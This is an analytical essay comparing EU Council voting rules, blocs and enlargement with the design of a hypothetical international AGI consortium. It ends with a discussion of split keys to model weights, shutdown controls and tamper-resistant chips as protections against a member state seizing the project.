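Under the European Union's reverse qualified majority rule, a recommendation from the European Commission takes effect unless the Council rejects it by a qualified majority within 90 days, according to *How to Overcome the Veto?* by BiEPAG, a group of policy researchers who work on the Balkans. Normally, a proposal's supporters must assemble 15 states with 65% of the population. Under the reverse rule, its opponents must do so instead, if the ordinary thresholds apply. Thirteen states, or four states with more than 35% of the population, can then save the recommendation by voting for it or abstaining.

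If each state had voted by coin toss while Britain was still a member, an ordinary proposal would have passed about 13% of the time, and a recommendation under the reverse rule would have survived about 87%.

The EU put this procedure into its revised method for accession talks in 2020, for certain cases where a candidate country stops or reverses its reforms. According to IEP Berlin's *A Europe that Acts* (2026), the framework for Montenegro's talks introduced qualified majority voting for penalising such backsliding, and Moldova's later introduced the reverse version. In practice, however, each step forward still needed all 27 governments to agree. As of March 2026, Hungary alone was blocking the EU from opening the first group of negotiating chapters with Ukraine.

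IEP Berlin argues that if a majority can penalise a candidate, a majority should also be able to reward one. It compares four possible rules for the steps between the start and end of accession talks, and finds that 26 states could outvote Hungary under all of them. One of the rules needs redrafting because it requires 72% of the states, or 20 of 27, but also lets any four states block. A proposal would therefore need 24 states, so the 72% threshold has no effect.

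The present asymmetry may be deliberate. Some governments fear that the others will admit a country before it is ready, so they want it to be easier to slow the process than to advance it. The same preference would be reasonable in an AGI consortium, where releasing a dangerous model could do more harm than delaying a safe one. The asymmetry is harder to defend when a government uses its veto over a quarrel unrelated to the candidate's reforms, which is IEP Berlin's main complaint.

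BiEPAG proposes using the reverse rule only where the Council's main task is to check whether a candidate's laws meet EU standards. Decisions about farm payments, regional funds, the rule of law and foreign policy would need the support of 72% of the states with 65% of the population. On the rule of law and foreign policy, a government could also refer the matter to national leaders, who decide by consensus. An AGI consortium could likewise limit the reverse rule to checks against agreed standards. If its safety staff found that a model had failed an agreed test, the finding could stand unless the members overturned it by the majority required for major decisions. The United States or any four partners could then uphold the finding by refusing to overturn it.

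The reverse rule gives much power to whoever makes the recommendation. In early Intelsat, an American company managed the satellites and cast the American votes. If the company that built a model also recommended its release, the reverse rule would in effect let it decide, since the partners could not stop the release without American votes.

On 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed using ordinary qualified majorities to open and close negotiating chapters, while keeping national vetoes over the start and end of the talks, according to DTT-NET's *EU Commission picks up old idea of Germany, France, Slovenia and EP* (2026). The proposal is not legally binding, as The New Union Post's *What is (and is not) in the pre-enlargement policy reviews* (2026) notes. Ten days later, The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026) reported no sign of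 a change of approach in the national leaders' conclusions. The EU could adopt a rule like BiEPAG's without a new treaty, but every government would have to agree.

Governments have found ways around a holdout. *Who Is the Swing Vote?* (Christie, 2026) mentions "strategic coffee breaks", new budget rebates, and a loan to Ukraine that went ahead without some members. These methods would be riskier in an AGI consortium. If the leading state and a few allies could proceed without the others whenever talks stalled, they would have little reason to negotiate.

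### Members that always vote together

A bloc is a group of members that always vote the same way. It changes every member's voting power, including that of members outside it. Suppose five members, A to E, have one vote each and the quota is three. Each member is decisive when the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of the 16 ways those four can vote, or 37.5%. The table shows how voting power changes if some of the members form a bloc.

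| Who votes together | How often each bloc is decisive | How often each remaining member is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 37.5% |
| A and B | 75% | 25% |
| A with B, and C with D | 50% | 50% |
| A, B and C | 100% | 0% |

When A and B combine, C, D and E lose a third of their power. If C and D respond by forming their own pair, E becomes as powerful as either pair, because any two of the three can win. If A, B and C combine, D and E become dummies. If these three settle their common position by a majority vote among themselves, each is decisive half the time, more often than before. A proposal can then pass with only two of the five members really in favour.

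The founders' test is vulnerable to the same effect. Five of the nine founders are the Five Eyes countries, and if they always voted together, they would need only one of the other four to pass a major decision.

| Who votes together | United States decisive | Japan, Germany, South Korea and the Netherlands decisive | Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand decisive | Proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
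| Nobody | 36% | 14% each | 14% each | 18% |
| The Five Eyes | 94%, as a bloc | 6% each | In the American bloc | 47% |
| Japan, Germany, South Korea and the Netherlands | 47% | 47%, as a bloc | 3% each | 23% |

The second bloc would be as powerful as the United States, since neither could pass anything without the other. The four remaining partners would hardly matter. Both blocs are plausible, because the Five Eyes share intelligence and the second bloc's four members have valuable places in the chip supply chain. If both formed, every major decision would need the agreement of both.

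The treaty's drafters could ask which members are likely to vote together and repeat the count with each group as one member. If the Five Eyes seemed likely to vote together, a major decision could also require two of the other four founders. An older approach is to write political blocs into the voting rules. According to Forethought's survey of international organisations, the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, founded in 1964, was the first to do this. But formal blocs can preserve a division that might otherwise fade.

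### Consensus and the use of formal power

Governments in the EU Council agree far more often than the coin-toss model predicts. If they voted at random, all 27 would vote yes about once in 134 million votes, but they actually do so more than half the time. EUmatrix's *EU Council consensus now below pre-Brexit levels* covers over 1,700 Council decisions from July 2009 to March 2025. More than 70% were unanimous between 2020 and 2022, during the pandemic and the first year of the full-scale war in Ukraine. The share has since fallen below 60%. EUmatrix's *EU Council* (2026), which adds the rest of 2025, again finds a trend towards fewer unanimous decisions and names Hungary as the main outlier. That may change now that Orbán has lost power.

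These figures depend on what counts as agreement and on which votes the Council publishes. *Documentation European Union Council Monitor* (Bochtler, Majewski and colleagues) describes a database of 1,635 public votes since 2010 in which an abstention does not count as opposition. Most are on finished laws. The Council does not publish most other votes, including those on its negotiating positions. It also tends to hold a formal vote only when it expects the proposal to pass, so a successful blocking minority may not appear in the public record.

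The voting rule can matter even when governments agree. A government that knows it would lose may settle for a small concession and vote yes, while one that could assemble a blocking minority can hold out for more. The German research institute SWP (2024) finds that governments generally seek consensus even when a majority would be enough, and that the majority almost never overrides a larger group. That pattern fits either a habit of consensus or careful attention to who could block. Laszlo (2025), a master's thesis on 784 EU laws, finds that the culture of consensus largely survived a series of crises, but that a group of eastern states increasingly tries to form blocking minorities.

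Formal voting power does not guarantee that a government gets its way. Brussels officials call an abstention a "German vote". Wimmel's *„The German Vote“ im Rat der Europäischen Union* shows that Britain, Hungary and Poland were in the minority more often than Germany between 2010 and 2023. But once he accounts for each government's ability to avoid voting no or abstaining, Germany, the member with the most voting power, does surprisingly badly.

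The best-known test of whether voting power matters uses the EU budget. Kauppi and Widgrén (2004), in *What determines EU decision making?*, reasoned that nobody can observe power directly, but that powerful states should be able to get more from the budget. They compared each member's share from 1976 to 2001 with its need, since the EU says it supports farming and poorer regions, and with its power in the Council according to voting-power indices. They attributed at least 60% of spending to power and the rest to need. When they used measures that allowed for governments with similar preferences voting together, power explained as much as 90%.

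This is good evidence that formal votes can matter even where governments usually agree. But the 90% figure depends on which governments the researchers assume will cooperate, and a flexible choice of coalitions makes it easier to fit the data. A state's bargaining skill could also have won it both extra votes and extra money, in which case the votes need not have caused the payments. Koenig and Braeuninger (1997) had already criticised studies of this type, arguing that neither power indices nor models of strategic bargaining adequately describe the EU's complex institutions. For example, the Council shares control of the budget with the European Parliament. Widgrén later examined how Council rules affect the balance between EU institutions as well as between states. One of the main lessons of *The Impact of Council Voting Rules on EU Decisionmaking* (Widgrén, 2008) is still that the rules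 matter.

A budget is also easier to divide than most decisions about AGI. A government can give up €100 million in return for a vote, but a model is either released or not. The results are therefore most relevant to how a consortium would share profits, computing time and data centres, where small contributors with decisive votes could probably negotiate favourable terms.

Forethought's survey notes that the IMF's executive board rarely takes formal votes. It also cites a 1980 observation that organisations with weighted votes reach consensus most often, partly because they have well-defined tasks and objective criteria. An AGI consortium would have few settled criteria for judging whether a new system was safe enough, so it would probably have to vote more often.

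### When members leave or join

A new member reduces every existing member's share of the votes, which can break up a blocking minority or make a new one possible. Britain's departure from the EU increased the remaining members' shares. Századvég reports a 2021 finding by the economist László Kóczy that the influence northern Europe lost through Brexit went largely to western Europe, while Croatia's arrival in 2013 changed little.

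The next table shows how a new member would affect particular coalitions. It takes today's EU population of about 450 million and adds either Britain's 69.6 million people or an assumed 35 million for Ukraine, whose wartime population is uncertain. The threshold for blocking is 35%.

| Group | If Britain had stayed | Today | If Ukraine joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and France | 29.1% | 33.7% | 31.2% |
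| Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark, with Britain in the first column | 36% | 26% | 24% |
| The six countries that did not support the Mercosur agreement | 27.2% | 31.4% | 29.2%, or 36.4% with Ukraine |

Brexit removed a possible northern blocking minority and made it much easier for Germany and France to form their own. They can now block a proposal with only Finland and Luxembourg as allies. If Ukraine joined the EU and supported the proposal, those four would have about 32.5% of the population, too little to block it.

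Ukraine would also be a valuable ally for opponents. With its support, the six countries that did not back the Mercosur agreement could have blocked it without Italy, provided Ukraine has more than about 25 million people. Ukraine's accession would barely affect the requirement on the number of states, because 13 opponents would still be enough to block in a Union of 28. At least one government has taken an interest in these shifts, since Estonia's Government Office worked with the University of Tartu to publish the calculator that IEP Berlin uses for votes after enlargement.

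Existing members may also worry about money, because if voting power brings money, every new vote puts some member's payments at risk. Kauppi and Widgrén used their earlier estimates in *Voting Rules and Budget Allocation in an Enlarged EU* to predict how enlargement would redistribute the budget.

Founders can demand protection while a candidate still needs their consent, but they lose much of this leverage once it joins. Intelsat's founders capped the votes of newcomers. Under the European Commission's October 2026 package, future accession treaties would include safeguards that could suspend a new member's vote in the Council in the most serious cases, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026). Euronews' *New EU members face 15-year probation period after joining the bloc* (2026) reports a 15-year probation period.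 Christie describes the underlying worry that new members will use their own vetoes.

Such terms can make existing members more willing to admit a newcomer, but they make joining less attractive. A country with no prospect of building AGI might accept a long probation, but China might not, and a consortium that hoped to stop China from racing would have to offer it better terms.

Square-root votes and the double majority both adjust automatically when a state joins, so the members need not renegotiate the formula. But each member's voting power still changes. If India joined a council of nine AGI founders, for example, the founders' voting power would change greatly.

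A treaty that instead raised the quota automatically to preserve the leading state's veto would work badly as the consortium grew. With India and China as members, the United States would have 12.5% of the square-root votes, so it would need a quota of at least about 87.5% to keep its veto. India and China would then each have a veto too, and Japan and Germany could block together. A clause requiring American consent to a short list of decisions would protect the United States without giving anyone else a veto. Other decisions could then follow a formula and a quota that both adjusted to new members.

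The founders' test needs a different adjustment because it does not change when countries join. The original nine could still control major decisions after others had paid for much of the project. The treaty could let a newcomer count as a founder after ten years of following the rules, which would give founders and newcomers a date to plan around.

### Votes and physical control

Votes matter only if the state that holds the data centres and the model weights respects them. MacAskill is particularly concerned that the United States might take full control of the data centres after the project creates AGI. The other founders could vote against this, but if the United States ignored the vote, the treaty alone would not return the data centres to the consortium.

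Proposals to prevent this rely on data centres in several countries, model weights that no member can unlock alone, and controls that can shut the machines down. Spreading out the data centres limits how much computing power one government can seize, but it would not stop a government from copying the weights and running the model elsewhere.

Splitting the key to the model weights addresses this more directly. But MacAskill's condition for unlocking them requires only the agreement of two thirds of the founders, with no vote by equity. Six partners could therefore unlock the weights without American consent, although the voting rules would not let them pass any decision without it. The United States would probably insist on holding a part of the key that is always required. The other parts could then be divided so that any five partners could complete the key.

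The shutdown controls would have the opposite problem if each founder could use them alone. New Zealand could then stop the whole project, even though it needs three other partners to block a decision under the founders' test. It could also threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated argument. Allowing a shutdown only by the United States or by four partners together would match the voting rule much better.

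All these mechanisms depend on hardware that the host country cannot bypass, and it is uncertain whether anyone can build such hardware. The chips have to unlock a model's weights to run it. Aarne and Petrie warn that someone who compromised even one protected device might be able to extract a powerful model.

Aarne and Petrie also expect governments to distrust security chips designed by a rival. Some people suspect the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards, and they think a flaw in physical protection could be even harder to spot. They suggest that rival blocs design the protection together and justify every choice, or that each device contain two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs disagree. Inspectors would also test a random sample of the finished chips. Testing one chip in a thousand would give them a 63% chance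 of catching at least one from a tampered batch of 1,000, but less than a 10% chance with a batch of 100.

A veto can make a security failure worse. Suppose one state finds a way around the protection on its own chips. If every update needs that state's signature, it can refuse to approve the repair and become the only member not bound by the rules. A treaty could prevent this by allowing a majority of members to approve urgent security repairs, though a state could then try to pass off a new restriction as a repair.

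Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a state would keep an agreement voluntarily. They give the agreement a value of 1, and a value of 0 both to losing an AI race and to a catastrophe. If winning the race is worth *U*, the risk of catastrophe in a race is *p*, and the state that breaks the agreement first wins with probability *s*, it does better to keep the agreement when

$$U \times (1 - p) \times s < 1$$

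In their example, where winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement holds if the first state to break it has less than about a 74% chance of winning. They conclude that two major powers could plausibly reach a stable agreement.

A consortium with one dominant member is a harder case. If the United States thought it had a 95% chance of winning, it would keep the agreement only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 30%. The two-sided model also ignores what the partners contribute. They could make the agreement worth more to the United States by sharing costs and supplying chips, and they could reduce its chance of winning alone by withholding chipmaking equipment. This leverage probably protects the partners better than their votes do, but only while the United States needs new equipment from them.
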